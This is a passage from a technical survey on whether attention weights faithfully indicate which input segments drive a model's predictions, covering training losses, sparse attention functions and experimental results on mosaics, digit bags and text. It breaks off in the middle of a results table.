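For class 2 in the table, 99 percent of the weight is on two segments that contain zero. Removing them changes nothing because they are already zero, so it would be wrong to read the weights as showing that these segments made the model answer "class 2". Replacing the −2 with 0 moves the attended input only from −0.02 to 0, and the answer is still "class 2". But replacing any one of the three segments with +2 raises the attended input above 1.9 and changes the answer to "class 1". The model answers "class 1" if some segment is +2 and "class 2" otherwise, so it relies on the absence of a +2 to identify class 2.

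These weights fail the label standard, since the −2 determines the correct label and gets almost no weight. The reliance standard is harder to apply, but the weights fail it too. Within the task, the background is always 0 and only the foreground can vary. Changing the foreground from −2 to +2 reverses the answer, so the output depends entirely on the segment with the least weight. Erasing the −2 has no effect on the answer, which might suggest that its tiny weight is faithful, but the erasure produces a mosaic with no foreground. The task never generates such a mosaic, so the erasure violates the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues. Even if the erasure test were accepted, the weights would fail it, because the two segments with nearly all of the weight also have no effect when erased.

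No other set of weights would have described this rule properly. The absence of +2 depends on all three segments together, but attention weights must sum to one, so they always highlight something.

The rule also affects the model's predictions outside the training data. Given three background segments, the model predicts class 2 with near certainty. A model that scored segments by 2|x| and placed its threshold at zero would be just as accurate on the task. But for three background segments, its attended input would fall exactly on the threshold, and it would give each class a probability of 0.5. The model with the misplaced weights is reliable only when the input contains one of the two foregrounds.

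In some tasks, the correct reason for an answer is that something is absent. In multiple-instance learning, an input is a bag of instances, and in the standard version the bag is positive if at least one instance is positive. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, applied attention to such bags and reported that the weights can be used to find the key instances. A common application is pathology, where the network divides a slide into thousands of patches and the training labels cover only the whole slide. A slide without cancer has no patch that makes it negative. Pandey and colleagues distinguish multiple-instance learning from their own task, in which a foreground is always present and only its class is unknown. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, study the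 same situation mathematically, with a signal in a few segments of each positive input and pure noise in every negative one. The negative inputs therefore have no segment that counts as correct under the label standard. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a 2026 review of the field, warns that high attention is easier to interpret in positive predictions than in negative ones.

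A related difficulty is that a single set of attention weights gives the same low value to an irrelevant instance and to one that counts against the label. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) tested standard attention on bags of handwritten digits with four classes: bags that contain an 8, a 9, both or neither. The researchers knew which digits supported each bag's label and which counted against it. The model classified the bags almost perfectly, with an AUC (a measure of how well it ranks bags by class) of 99.1 out of 100. Its weights also identified supporting digits well, scoring 86.8 out of 100. But when low weight was used as a sign of contrary evidence, the average score over both kinds of evidence was only 53.1. Training a second set of attention weights for the contrary evidence raised that average to 89.7.

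### The same failure in larger experiments

Pandey and colleagues' examples show that these failures can happen, but each uses a single model trained on data made for the purpose. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (*Is Attention Interpretation?*, 2022) measured how often something similar happens in multiple-instance learning. They built bags of 250 instances from random vectors, handwritten digits or single-cell measurements, and hid the instance labels during training. For each task, they picked the five model settings with the best validation accuracy, as a researcher without instance labels would, and trained a model with each setting 100 times from different random starting points.

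They scored the weights by the chance that a positive instance gets more weight than a negative one, which is 0.5 for random weights and 1 for a perfect ranking. On the simplest task, with vectors of four random numbers, every model reached 100 percent validation accuracy, but the weights scored 0.75 on average. In one setting, the best and worst copies of the same model scored 0.74 apart, although they differed only in their random initialization. Since no score can exceed 1, the worst copy scored at most 0.26, so it gave negative instances more weight than positive ones in most comparisons.

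The way Haab and colleagues built these bags makes the third error mode likely. Each of the four numbers in an instance averages 0 for negative instances and 1 for positive ones, and about half of the instances in a positive bag are positive. A plain average over a positive bag is therefore close to 0.5 in each number, give or take about 0.07, while the average over a negative bag is close to 0. Models can thus classify the bags with equal weights, without finding the positive instances. This fits the finding that the models with poor weights gave nearly uniform attention to most instances and singled out a small minority that was not always positive.

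On this simplest task, only about 5 percent of single models scored below 0.65, which Haab and colleagues treated as bad. The share rose to 69 percent on a task where a bag of random vectors was positive only if it contained two different kinds of instance. Averaging the attention weights of 20 models with different settings reduced these shares to 0 and 15 percent. Across all their tasks, validation accuracy poorly predicted which models had good attention weights.

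### Where training does find the right segment

Mathematicians have also proved that training leads attention to the right place on some tasks. Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024), in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, studied inputs in which a single hidden token determines a number instead of a class. The relevant token's vector is shifted in a fixed direction, k*, and the output is its component along a second direction, v*, at right angles to the first. They proved that a simplified attention layer recovers both directions through gradient descent, so it learns both which token is relevant and how to compute the output from it. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, showed that for a wider family of such tasks, softmax attention can reach the lowest error possible for any predictor, and does so when its learned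 vectors line up with k* and v*.

These results do not contradict those of Pandey and colleagues, because the tasks differ. In the task Duranthon and colleagues study, the direction k* marks every relevant token, whatever the output. They note that without some such structure "there is little hope" of finding the relevant token. Selective dependence classification has some structure, since foreground and background come from different distributions, but the foreground classes need not share a mark. In the one-number example, they share none that a linear score could use.

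The other difference is how much harm misplaced weight does. In the task of Marion and colleagues, background tokens vary at random along v*, so any weight on them adds error to the predicted number. In the three-segment example, the background is exactly zero and a classifier only needs the attended input to fall on the correct side of a threshold, so weight on the background does almost no harm. This difference probably matters as much as the mark, because in the illustration of the first error mode, training missed a suitable direction even though one existed.

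In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer classifier that learns its word vectors as well as its attention. They proved that its attention ends up selecting the words that predict the label, and they observed similar behaviour on film and business reviews.

### Limits of the set-up

Pandey and colleagues call their task "cartoon-like" and do not expect real image patches to satisfy its assumptions. Focus accuracy assumes that one segment should rank first, so it has no obvious meaning when an answer depends on several segments at once.

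The independence of the background segments is just as artificial. It makes misplaced weight easy to recognise, but it excludes the most familiar cause, a background that helps predict the label, like the grass around a dog. Marion and colleagues acknowledge the same two simplifications in their own task, a single relevant token and independent tokens.

The figures of 67 and 70 percent also depend on where Pandey and colleagues placed the classes in two dimensions, so they are not estimates of how often attention misleads in practice. When the segments were photographs and both parts of the model were deep networks, ordinary softmax attention reached 95 percent accuracy with a focus accuracy of about 80 percent, a smaller gap than in the illustrations.

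## How the training loss shapes where attention lands

The training loss that Pandey and colleagues used does not penalize attention weight on the background as long as the classification model can still recover the label from the weighted average of the segments. In their 2023 study, Vashisht and Ramaswamy compared this loss with two others that classify the segments one at a time and therefore usually penalize weight on the background.

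### Three losses

Let p(v) be the probability that the classification model gives to the true class when it receives the vector v. For segments x₁ to xₘ with attention weights α₁ to αₘ, the losses are:

- Soft attention: −log p(α₁x₁ + … + αₘxₘ)
- Hard attention: −[α₁ log p(x₁) + … + αₘ log p(xₘ)]
- Latent-variable marginal likelihood: −log[α₁ p(x₁) + … + αₘ p(xₘ)]

The latent variable is the position of the foreground. If each weight is the probability that its segment is the foreground, the sum inside the last logarithm is the probability of the true label, averaged over the possible positions. Marginal likelihood is therefore the exact likelihood for selective dependence classification. Hard attention averages the logarithms instead. Its loss is at least as large because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality).

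The marginal likelihood and hard attention losses differ greatly when the classification model is confident and wrong about a background segment. Suppose the foreground and one background segment each have half the weight, and the model gives the true class a probability of 1 on the foreground and 0.01 on the background. The marginal likelihood loss is 0.68, and the hard attention loss is 2.30. Hard attention therefore pushes the classification model much more strongly toward less confident predictions.

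Soft attention needs less computation than marginal likelihood because it runs the classification model once per input rather than once per segment. Hard attention can avoid the extra runs by picking one segment at random, with the attention weights as probabilities, and classifying only that one. Xu and colleagues trained one version of their captioning network this way with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. Choices of patches that gave the correct caption a higher log probability earned a larger reward. Calculating the marginal likelihood exactly can become impossible when an output has many words. Vashisht and Ramaswamy point out that a five-word caption for an image with 196 segments allows 196⁵ sequences of positions, or about 289 billion.

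At prediction time, a hard attention model classifies only its highest-scoring segment. A segment with a small weight can't supply the answer, so most of the gap between weight and influence disappears under the reliance standard. The weights can still fail the label standard, because the model may choose a segment that isn't the foreground.

### The incentive to attend better

To isolate the effect of each loss, Vashisht and Ramaswamy held the foreground's weight at a fixed value, α, and divided the rest equally among the background segments. They trained only the classification model and then asked how much the loss would fall if α rose slightly. This is the focus improvement incentive:

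incentive = −(rate of change of the expected loss with α)

Suppose α = 0.5, there are three equally likely classes, and the classification model can recognise every kind of segment. With soft attention, the attended input is half foreground, so a good enough classification model can bring the loss to 0. With hard attention, background segments make up half the weight in the loss, and they carry no information about the label. The model does best on them by giving each class a probability of 1/3, which gives a loss of log 3, or 1.10. The lowest reachable loss is therefore 0.5 × 1.10 = 0.55. With marginal likelihood, the lowest reachable loss is −log(0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.41.

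The same calculation for other values of α gives these minimum losses:

| Weight on the foreground | Soft | Hard | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The zero losses rest on the assumption that the classification model can separate the mixtures, which is harder when α is small. In the experiments on photographs, the soft attention loss eventually reached zero for moderately large values of α, while the other two losses levelled off above zero whenever α was below 1.

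The formula that Vashisht and Ramaswamy print for hard attention with a fixed focus has a plus sign before the background term:

−α log p(foreground) + [(1 − α)/(m − 1)] × (sum of log p over the background segments)

The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint for a minus. The paper's general definition of hard attention has a minus sign in front of every term. With a plus, the model could lower the loss without limit by pushing the true class's probability toward zero on background segments, and the loss curves could not level off above zero, as they do.

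These minimum losses determine the incentive to put more weight on the foreground. Once the soft attention loss is near zero, more foreground weight can't reduce it much further, so the incentive fades during training, and it fades sooner when α is already large. With marginal likelihood, the incentive remains at every value of α, although it weakens somewhat as α grows.

With hard attention, if α starts small, the incentive to move weight to the foreground stays very small for a long time. An untrained focus model gives each of 20 segments a weight of 0.05. With three classes, the classification model can then lower its hard attention loss only from 1.10, the loss from guessing, to 1.04. It learns slowly from such a weak signal, and until it recognises the foreground, moving weight there gains little. The small starting α only slows learning, because for a fully trained classification model,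 moving weight from background to foreground replaces a loss of 1.10 with a loss of 0, so the incentive is 1.10 whatever the value of α.

When Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained both parts together on mosaics of five photographs, the models behaved as this analysis predicts. Models with soft attention gave confident answers but often put an intermediate weight on the foreground. Models with hard attention put either very little or nearly all of their weight there, and their answers were less confident. Models trained with marginal likelihood usually gave confident answers and also put either very little or nearly all of their weight on the foreground.

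### An exactly solvable case

Vashisht and Ramaswamy also derived equations for training in a very simple version of the task, the linear orthogonal setting. Each foreground class is one fixed vector of length 1, at right angles to the vectors of the other classes. The background has an average of zero and is at right angles to all the class vectors. Both parts of the model are linear, and their weights start at zero.

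Under these conditions, training changes only two numbers. The first, μ, is the strength of the classification model, and the second, ν, is the score that the focus model gives to every foreground segment. With C classes, the foreground's weight and the soft attention model's probability for the true class are:

α = exp(ν) / [exp(ν) + m − 1]

p = exp(αμ) / [exp(αμ) + C − 1]

Because p depends on α and μ only through their product, a classification model twice as strong makes up for halving the weight on the foreground. The incentive for soft attention is μ(1 − p), which shrinks rapidly as the answers become confident. With three classes, α = 0.5 and μ = 10, this incentive is 0.13, compared with 1.10 for hard attention and 1.00 for marginal likelihood. If μ doubles to 20, the soft incentive drops to about 0.002, while the other two hardly change.

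All three losses lead to the same ideal solution in this setting, apart from its scale. In simulations of the equations, marginal likelihood converged fastest, and hard attention ended with the largest ν and therefore the most concentrated weights.

This setting explains the differences between the losses better than it explains severe failures. With three classes and five segments, the equations for soft attention predict that about 0.89 of the weight will be on the foreground when the loss reaches 0.01. This is far better than soft attention did on photographs. Every foreground class also receives the same score in this setting, so no class can score below the background, as happens in the first error mode of Pandey and colleagues.

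Lu, Mao and Nayak (2021), in *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models*, had proved a similarly favourable result for a simple text classification task. If a linear classifier receives the attended input, training must converge to attending to the words that distinguish the classes. Neither result covers the deep models that Vashisht and Ramaswamy used to classify photographs.

### Starting soft and continuing hard

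Soft attention provides a useful incentive early in training and hard attention provides one later, so Vashisht and Ramaswamy proposed a hybrid that trains a model with soft attention and then continues training it with hard attention. Unlike marginal likelihood, the hybrid never needs to classify every segment of an input.

They evaluated it with the strongly accurate interpretable fraction (SAIF), the share of inputs on which the foreground's weight and the probability of the true class are both high, with a threshold of 0.8 in these experiments. SAIF is stricter than focus accuracy because it excludes inputs on which the foreground ranks first but has a weight of only 0.3.

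The mosaics came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories respectively. HateXplain consists of social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal, and annotators marked the words that justified the label. For these posts, the foreground's weight is the total weight on the marked words. All methods had equal computing time. Each cell below gives SAIF and then accuracy, in percent.

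| Data | Soft | Hard | Hybrid | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 segments | 37.1 / 75.3 | 37.8 / 63.3 | 59.0 / 76.6 | 62.0 / 77.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 segments | 23.8 / 65.2 | 1.9 / 42.1 | 38.2 / 66.0 | 47.2 / 71.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 segments | 79.2 / 83.2 | 13.6 / 46.6 | 83.2 / 80.0 | 77.5 / 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 segments | 67.0 / 72.2 | 1.7 / 8.2 | 66.8 / 71.0 | 66.5 / 69.0 |
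| HateXplain, standard embeddings | 4.6 / 51.6 | 2.7 / 54.3 | 21.6 / 54.6 | 22.6 / 54.6 |
| HateXplain, self-attention embeddings | 9.2 / 49.6 | 23.4 / 49.8 | 24.6 / 49.0 | 19.2 / 44.7 |

On CIFAR-10 with five segments, the hybrid raised SAIF by 22 points over soft attention and accuracy by about one point. The two models differed much more in where they put their weight than in how often they were right. Going from 5 to 20 segments lowered SAIF for every method, and most for hard attention, which is consistent with its weak early incentive. Hard attention's accuracy of 42 percent on a three-class task shows that it had learned little in the available time, so its SAIF of 1.9 reflects poor classification as well as misplaced weight.

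Only some of Vashisht and Ramaswamy's data support their claim that marginal likelihood is clearly superior. On CIFAR-100, soft attention had a higher SAIF than marginal likelihood with both 5 and 20 segments, and it had the highest accuracy of all four methods. They don't explain the difference. A task with more classes may keep the soft attention loss above zero for longer, which would make the incentive last longer too. But the CIFAR-100 experiments also used different networks and 50,000 training mosaics instead of 10,000, so it is hard to isolate the cause.

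The hybrid's SAIF of 83.2 on CIFAR-100 with five segments can't be right as printed. An input counts towards SAIF only if the model classifies it correctly, so SAIF cannot exceed the hybrid's accuracy of 80.0. Soft attention's accuracy is also listed as 83.2, so the SAIF figure may be a copying error.

The HateXplain results are harder to interpret because no method got more than 55 percent of the posts right. With standard embeddings, the hybrid and marginal likelihood put high weight on the marked words far more often than the other two methods. With embeddings from a self-attention layer, hard attention overtook marginal likelihood, and the hybrid led by about one point. These results have no error bars, so small differences mean little. The task also violates the assumption of a single decisive segment, because several words in a post may together justify its label.

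All three losses allow a model to treat one class as background. In the earlier three-segment example, a focus model that scores +2 far above 0, and 0 far above −2, can have almost no loss under all three, because the classification model only has to label +2 as class 1 and 0 as class 2.

The fixed-focus analysis misses this solution because it gives the foreground the same weight in every class. Hard attention and marginal likelihood limit misplaced attention to one class, since a background segment alone can support only one answer. With soft attention, the weight can be misplaced for several classes at once, and the classifier can still distinguish their mixtures. The hybrid's hard stage would not correct the attention in the example above, because the loss is already close to zero when that stage begins.

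### The losses on translation and questions about images

Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, had already compared the three losses on German-to-English translation and on answering questions about photographs. They also introduced a fourth method, variational attention. During training, a helper network receives both the input and the correct output, and proposes which input segment produced that output. The main model learns to predict the output from the proposed segment and to bring its attention weights closer to the proposal. At test time, the main model works without the helper.

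The table shows the results that Deng and colleagues obtained by summing over all segments during training, so sampling noise does not affect them. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations. Entropy measures how widely the translation model spreads its attention weight, and is 0 when one word has all the weight.

| Method | Translation (BLEU) | Entropy of the weights | Questions (score) |
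|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 32.77 | 1.24 | 58.93 |
| Hard | 31.40 | 0.05 | 57.60 |
| Marginal likelihood | 33.29 | 0.82 | 60.33 |
| Variational | 33.68 | 0.54 | 58.44 |

Hard attention did worse than soft attention even without sampling noise, which suggests that the loss itself contributes to hard attention's poor performance. As in the experiments on photographs, soft attention spread its weight more widely than hard attention or marginal likelihood. Entropy, the measure of spread here, doesn't measure whether the weight is on the correct word, so this comparison supports the claim about concentration but not the one about correct placement.

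Deng and colleagues also tested models using a different attention method from the one used in training. A model trained with soft attention performed almost as well when it classified its five highest-weighted words separately and combined the answers. Models trained to treat the choice of word as a latent variable did badly when they had to classify an average of the words at test time. The model trained with soft attention had apparently learned to handle both single words and mixtures, at least in translation.

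They doubted that their approach would scale to transformers. The best translation models of 2018 computed the equivalent of about 150 sets of attention weights for each translated word, and the number of combinations of choices grows exponentially with the number of sets.

### Selectors that pass on the label

A related line of work trains text classifiers to select their own evidence. In the original design (Lei et al., 2016), a selector gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale, the part of the text that should justify the answer. A classifier then receives only a rationale sampled from these probabilities. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) explains that this ensures the selected words were responsible for the classification. In hard attention terms, the selector is the focus model and the classifier is the classification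 model.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the selector has access to the whole text, so it can predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of words. For example, it could select the first sentence of every positive review and the last sentence of every negative one. If opening and closing sentences differ in style, the classifier can learn to tell them apart and predict the label accurately. Its output then depends on the selected words, even though those words don't justify the label. Researchers call this degeneration.

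The basic focus model of Pandey and colleagues is less prone to this problem because it scores each segment without seeing the others. The risk is considerable for text. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that the network it used degenerated in most cases, usually in a way tied to position and often involving the first sentence. Its remedy was to keep only versions of the model that selected sentences from roughly the same positions for both classes. This check needs no annotated rationales, but it can detect only codes based on position.

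Other remedies change how the selector and the classifier learn. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes one method that gives them different learning rates and another that makes them share an encoder. It credits the shared encoder with the strongest improvement among methods that give both parts extra information about the full text, but also cites a 2022 argument that some of these methods can't guarantee success.

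Another method, A2R, resembles a mixture of hard and soft attention. According to *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), A2R uses the selector's soft attention weights to pass information from the full text to the classifier. The paper also notes that recent experiments with pretrained language models still produced poor rationales.

### Learning speed in self-attention

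Learning rates also matter when the loss stays the same. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) extended their fixed-focus analysis to a one-layer transformer, in which the query and key matrices determine the attention weights and the value and output matrices turn the attended input into a prediction. They used an artificial task with four kinds of word sequence, held the total weight on the informative words fixed, and trained the value and output matrices. When these two matrices were separate, as is usual, the loss came close to zero at a weight of only 0.2. The incentive to increase attention to the informative words lasted long enough for their weight to rise to about 0.4, then faded quickly.

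They proved that, in a simplified version of this model, the ratio of the two learning rates controls how concentrated attention becomes. Nearly all of the weight ended up on informative words when the queries and keys learned 100 times faster than the values and outputs, but the weights stayed close to uniform when the queries and keys learned 100 times more slowly. The loss went to zero in both cases.

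On three real datasets, speeding up query and key learning by a factor of 20 to 100 increased the share of examples with most of the attention weight on relevant words. The share rose from 0 to 43.5 percent on HateXplain, from 41.7 to 76.9 percent on a task of matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, and from 12.7 to 43.0 percent on question answering with a six-layer model. Task performance also improved by about one point in each case, with HateXplain accuracy rising from 55.7 to 56.9 percent.

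Average sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores also improved on all three datasets. The evidence of greater faithfulness is clearest for question answering, where comprehensiveness rose from 0.38 to 0.53, each with a margin of error of 0.03. For the verb task, the margins are too wide to establish an improvement. Vashisht and Ramaswamy caution that sharper attention is not necessarily a trustworthy explanation.

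It is less clear which part learns faster in ordinary training. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) reports that the weights adjust quickly and the values slowly. But Tian and colleagues assume the values and outputs learn faster in a 2023 analysis that Vashisht and Ramaswamy used as the basis for their artificial task. The order probably depends on the architecture and the starting point, so researchers would have to measure it for each model.

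Attention can also become concentrated when the task doesn't require it. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) studied a minimal model that learns a set of value vectors and one set of softmax weights over them. Many solutions with evenly spread weights would fit the model's target, but they proved that training with the logistic loss, which is standard in binary classification, moves all of the weight to a single vector in the limit. Their guarantee tightens only with the logarithm of training time, so it is compatible with the spread-out weights that soft attention shows when training stops earlier. The vector that receives all the weight is the one that pointed furthest in the useful direction at the start. A different random start would therefore produce equally sharp attention on a different vector for the same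 task.

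## Sparse weights and the layer at which segments are averaged

Pandey and colleagues noticed that accurate models with a wrong focus usually spread their weights over several segments. One possible remedy is to train the model to put its weight on only one or a few segments. This doesn't require knowing where the foreground is, and it may force the model to pick the right segment. But the spread may be only a symptom of the wrong focus, and the model could still pick a background segment.

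### Three ways to concentrate the weights

The entropy penalty keeps softmax but adds a cost for spread-out weights to the loss, based on their entropy:

Ent(α) = −(α₁ log α₁ + … + αₘ log αₘ)

Entropy is highest when all weights are equal, reaching log m for m segments, or 2.20 for nine. Pandey and colleagues added λ · Ent(α) to the usual loss and tried values of λ from 0.001 to 0.005. Even uniform weights therefore add at most 0.011 to the loss, about one percent of the loss from guessing among three classes.

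Sparsemax replaces the softmax function itself. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, defined it as the set of weights closest to the scores:

sparsemax(e) = the α that minimises (α₁ − e₁)² + … + (αₘ − eₘ)²

The weights must still be non-negative and sum to one. The solution subtracts the same threshold, τ, from every score and sets negative results to zero, so αᵢ = max(eᵢ − τ, 0).

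If three segments have scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, giving all of them some weight would require τ = (2.1 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.37. The third weight would then be negative, so sparsemax sets it to 0. The other two scores add up to 2.0, which gives τ = (2.0 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Sparsemax gives a segment all the weight when its score is at least 1 higher than the next highest.

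Spherical softmax squares the scores:

αᵢ = eᵢ² / (e₁² + … + eₘ²)

For the same scores, spherical softmax gives weights of 0.69, 0.31 and 0.005. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018) point out in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* that this function produces an exact zero only when a score is exactly zero, and that a higher score doesn't always get more weight if some scores are negative. Subtracting 1 from all three scores gives 0.2, −0.2 and −0.9. Softmax and sparsemax return the same weights as before, but spherical softmax gives 0.91 of the weight to the third segment, which has the lowest score.

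### What concentration does to a wrong focus

In the earlier three-segment example, the background is 0, the foreground is +2 for class 1 and −2 for class 2, and a linear focus model scores each segment as 2x. Changing only the function that turns scores into weights gives these results:

| Function | Weights for +2, 0, 0 | Weights for −2, 0, 0 | Attended inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | 0.009, 0.495, 0.495 | 1.93 and −0.02 |
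| Sparsemax | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 and 0 |
| Spherical softmax | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 and −2 |

With sparsemax, the foreground of class 2 gets no weight at all, yet a classification model with a threshold of 1 is still always right. Training can't easily undo this because, as Martins and Astudillo showed, a segment with zero weight gets no gradient. Inputs of class 1 don't help either, since small changes in the scores have no effect on the weights when one segment already has all of it. The focus model in this example would stop learning, though in a larger network other inputs could still change the shared parameters.

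The entropy penalty also pushes weight away from the foreground, which is the wrong direction. For class 2, the entropy of the softmax weights is 0.74, and it would fall to 0.69 if the foreground lost its remaining 0.9 percent of the weight.

Spherical softmax solves the problem because it squares the scores, which supplies the x² that a linear focus model can't compute. But focus accuracy is calculated by comparing the scores themselves, and in class 2 the foreground's score is −4 while the background's is 0. The foreground would therefore be counted as a failure even though it has all the weight. This makes focus accuracy a less dependable guide to the weights under spherical softmax than under softmax or sparsemax.

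### Results on photographs and synthetic clusters

Pandey and colleagues compared these methods, along with hard attention, on two versions of selective dependence classification. Both versions had three foreground classes and nine segments per mosaic. One used 40,000 mosaics of CIFAR-10 photographs, with a quarter held out for testing. The other used 6,000 synthetic mosaics, in which each segment is two numbers drawn from clusters of points, with half held out for testing. In the table, FT is focus accuracy and "segments" is the average number of segments with a weight above 0.01.

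| Averaging raw segments | Photographs: FT | Accuracy | Segments | Synthetic: FT | Accuracy | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8 | 95.0 | 4.2 | 77.8 | 98.9 | 2.4 |
| Entropy penalty | 80.0 | 94.8 | 3.5 | 77.3 | 99.1 | 2.1 |
| Sparsemax | 91.4 | 95.8 | 1.9 | 77.1 | 98.6 | 1.6 |
| Spherical softmax | 91.1 | 95.2 | 2.6 | 71.8 | 96.2 | 3.3 |
| Hard attention | 87.6 | 92.1 | 1.3 | 12.1 | 97.3 | 1.2 |

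On the photographs, sparsemax and spherical softmax raised focus accuracy by more than 11 points and barely changed accuracy. Subtracting focus accuracy from accuracy gives the minimum share of mosaics that the model classified correctly while focusing on the wrong segment. That minimum was 15 percent with softmax and 4 percent with sparsemax. The entropy penalty was weak and, unsurprisingly, made no difference to focus.

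The photograph results are averages over three runs (two for the entropy penalty) and have no error bars. Haab and colleagues found that attention quality can vary enormously between copies of one model, so three runs are few. The 11-point gap is still probably real, because it appears with two different functions.

This result did not carry over to the synthetic data. Sparsemax narrowed the weights from 2.4 to 1.6 segments, but focus accuracy stayed at about 77 percent, and spherical softmax lowered it. On at least 21 percent of the synthetic mosaics, a sparsemax model gave the right answer while putting its largest weight on a background segment. Sparse weights can therefore concentrate on the wrong segment, and a reader would have less reason to doubt them than a diffuse map.

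The most extreme apparent case of this is hard attention on synthetic data, with a reported focus accuracy of 12.1 percent and a classification accuracy of 97.3 percent. These figures can't both be right if the model worked as described. A background segment carries no information about the label, so the mosaics in which hard attention picks one can add at most 33 points of accuracy, which limits the total to about 45 percent. The focus accuracy is close to the 11.1 percent expected by chance with nine segments, so the evaluation may have used the wrong foreground positions. Pandey and colleagues cite the poor synthetic results as a reason not to use hard attention in most applications, but its slower training and lower accuracy on photographs are better reasons.

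Concentration also predicts focus poorly within the table. On the photographs, spherical softmax had slightly higher entropy than ordinary softmax (1.06 against 1.03) but much better focus. Hard attention had the most concentrated weights but focused worse than either sparsemax or spherical softmax. The gains from sparsemax and spherical softmax may therefore come more from how they change learning than from sparsity.

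### Averaging hidden features

So far the models have averaged the raw segments. Most practical attention models instead average features that a network has computed from each segment:

x̃ = α₁φ(x₁) + … + αₘφ(xₘ)

The captioning network of Xu and colleagues, for example, averages the output of a convolutional layer. Pandey and colleagues took φ from a hidden layer of the focus model and used the same features to score the segments and to form the attended input. They used the sixth layer for photographs and the second for synthetic data. The focus model still processed each segment separately.

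| Averaging hidden features | Photographs: FT | Accuracy | Segments | Synthetic: FT | Accuracy | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 86.2 | 95.1 | 4.7 | 87.0 | 99.7 | 4.8 |
| Entropy penalty | 83.6 | 95.4 | 3.6 | 87.9 | 99.9 | 3.7 |
| Sparsemax | 85.5 | 94.2 | 2.5 | 87.2 | 99.8 | 2.7 |
| Spherical softmax | 91.3 | 95.1 | 4.8 | 89.1 | 99.8 | 5.0 |
| Hard attention | 86.5 | 74.5 | 1.5 | 10.6 | 84.9 | 1.2 |

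With softmax, focus accuracy rose by 6 points on the photographs and 9 on the synthetic data, even though the weights became more spread out. Spherical softmax had the best focus in both tasks and also used the most segments. Sparsemax lost 6 points on the photographs and ended slightly below softmax. The choice of layer therefore matters about as much as the choice of function, and sparsemax clearly improved on softmax in only one of the four settings.

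Pandey and colleagues suggest that averaging hidden features helps most when foreground and background segments are similar. They did not test this. A test would have to vary only that similarity, but their two datasets differ in many other ways.

The improvement may have other explanations. When the classification model receives the focus model's features, its errors also train those features, so the focus model gets a more direct signal about what distinguishes the classes. In the synthetic task, the attended input also grew from 2 numbers to 50. A larger vector should make mixtures easier to separate, which could by itself allow a worse focus, so the improvement more likely comes from the shared features than from the larger vector.

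Averaging can also come after classification. An additive model scores each segment for each class and then adds up the scores, so a segment can count against a class. Chraki and colleagues included such a model in their tests on bags of digits. In the four-class task, the model's attention weights scored 53.4 out of 100 at identifying both supporting and contrary digits, while its individual digit scores reached 76.8. On supporting digits alone, the digit scores did somewhat worse than the weights, at 76.4 against 82.1. Results varied by 12 to 15 points between runs in three of these four cases. The additive model was also slightly worse than standard attention at classifying the bags, with an AUC of 97.0 against 99.1.

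### When the evidence is not sparse

In pathology, some researchers have tried to spread the weights out. *AEM* (2024) treats concentrated attention as a problem in classifying tissue slides and trains the model towards higher entropy, the reverse of the penalty above. It reports that slides with higher attention entropy were classified more accurately. Accuracy is little evidence of whether the weights were in the right place, but *Sm* (2024) compared attention with labels for individual patches and found that smoother attention maps located the relevant tissue better.

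These findings are compatible with the gains on photographs, because sparse weights can match the evidence only if the evidence is equally sparse. A mosaic has exactly one foreground segment, whereas a tumour can cover many neighbouring patches. A model that puts all its weight on three of 500 tumour patches may classify the slide correctly, but its map will miss nearly all of the tumour.

### Sparse attention over encoded text

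In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) asked whether sparse weights still identify a small set of influential words when the weights apply to an encoder's hidden states, each of which mixes several words. They trained recurrent classifiers and small two-layer transformers on three of the tasks Jain and Wallace had used: IMDb film reviews, SST film reviews, and 20News posts about baseball and hockey.

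They controlled sparsity with sparsegen, a function from Laha and colleagues that divides the scores by 1 − λ before applying sparsemax. A larger λ gives sparser weights. In the earlier example with scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 changes the weights from 0.7, 0.3 and 0 to 0.9, 0.1 and 0.

The table shows Kendall's tau between the attention weights and gradient scores, first for the hidden states and then for the input words.

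| Model and data | Hidden states: softmax | Hidden states: sparsemax | Words: softmax | Words: sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDb | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
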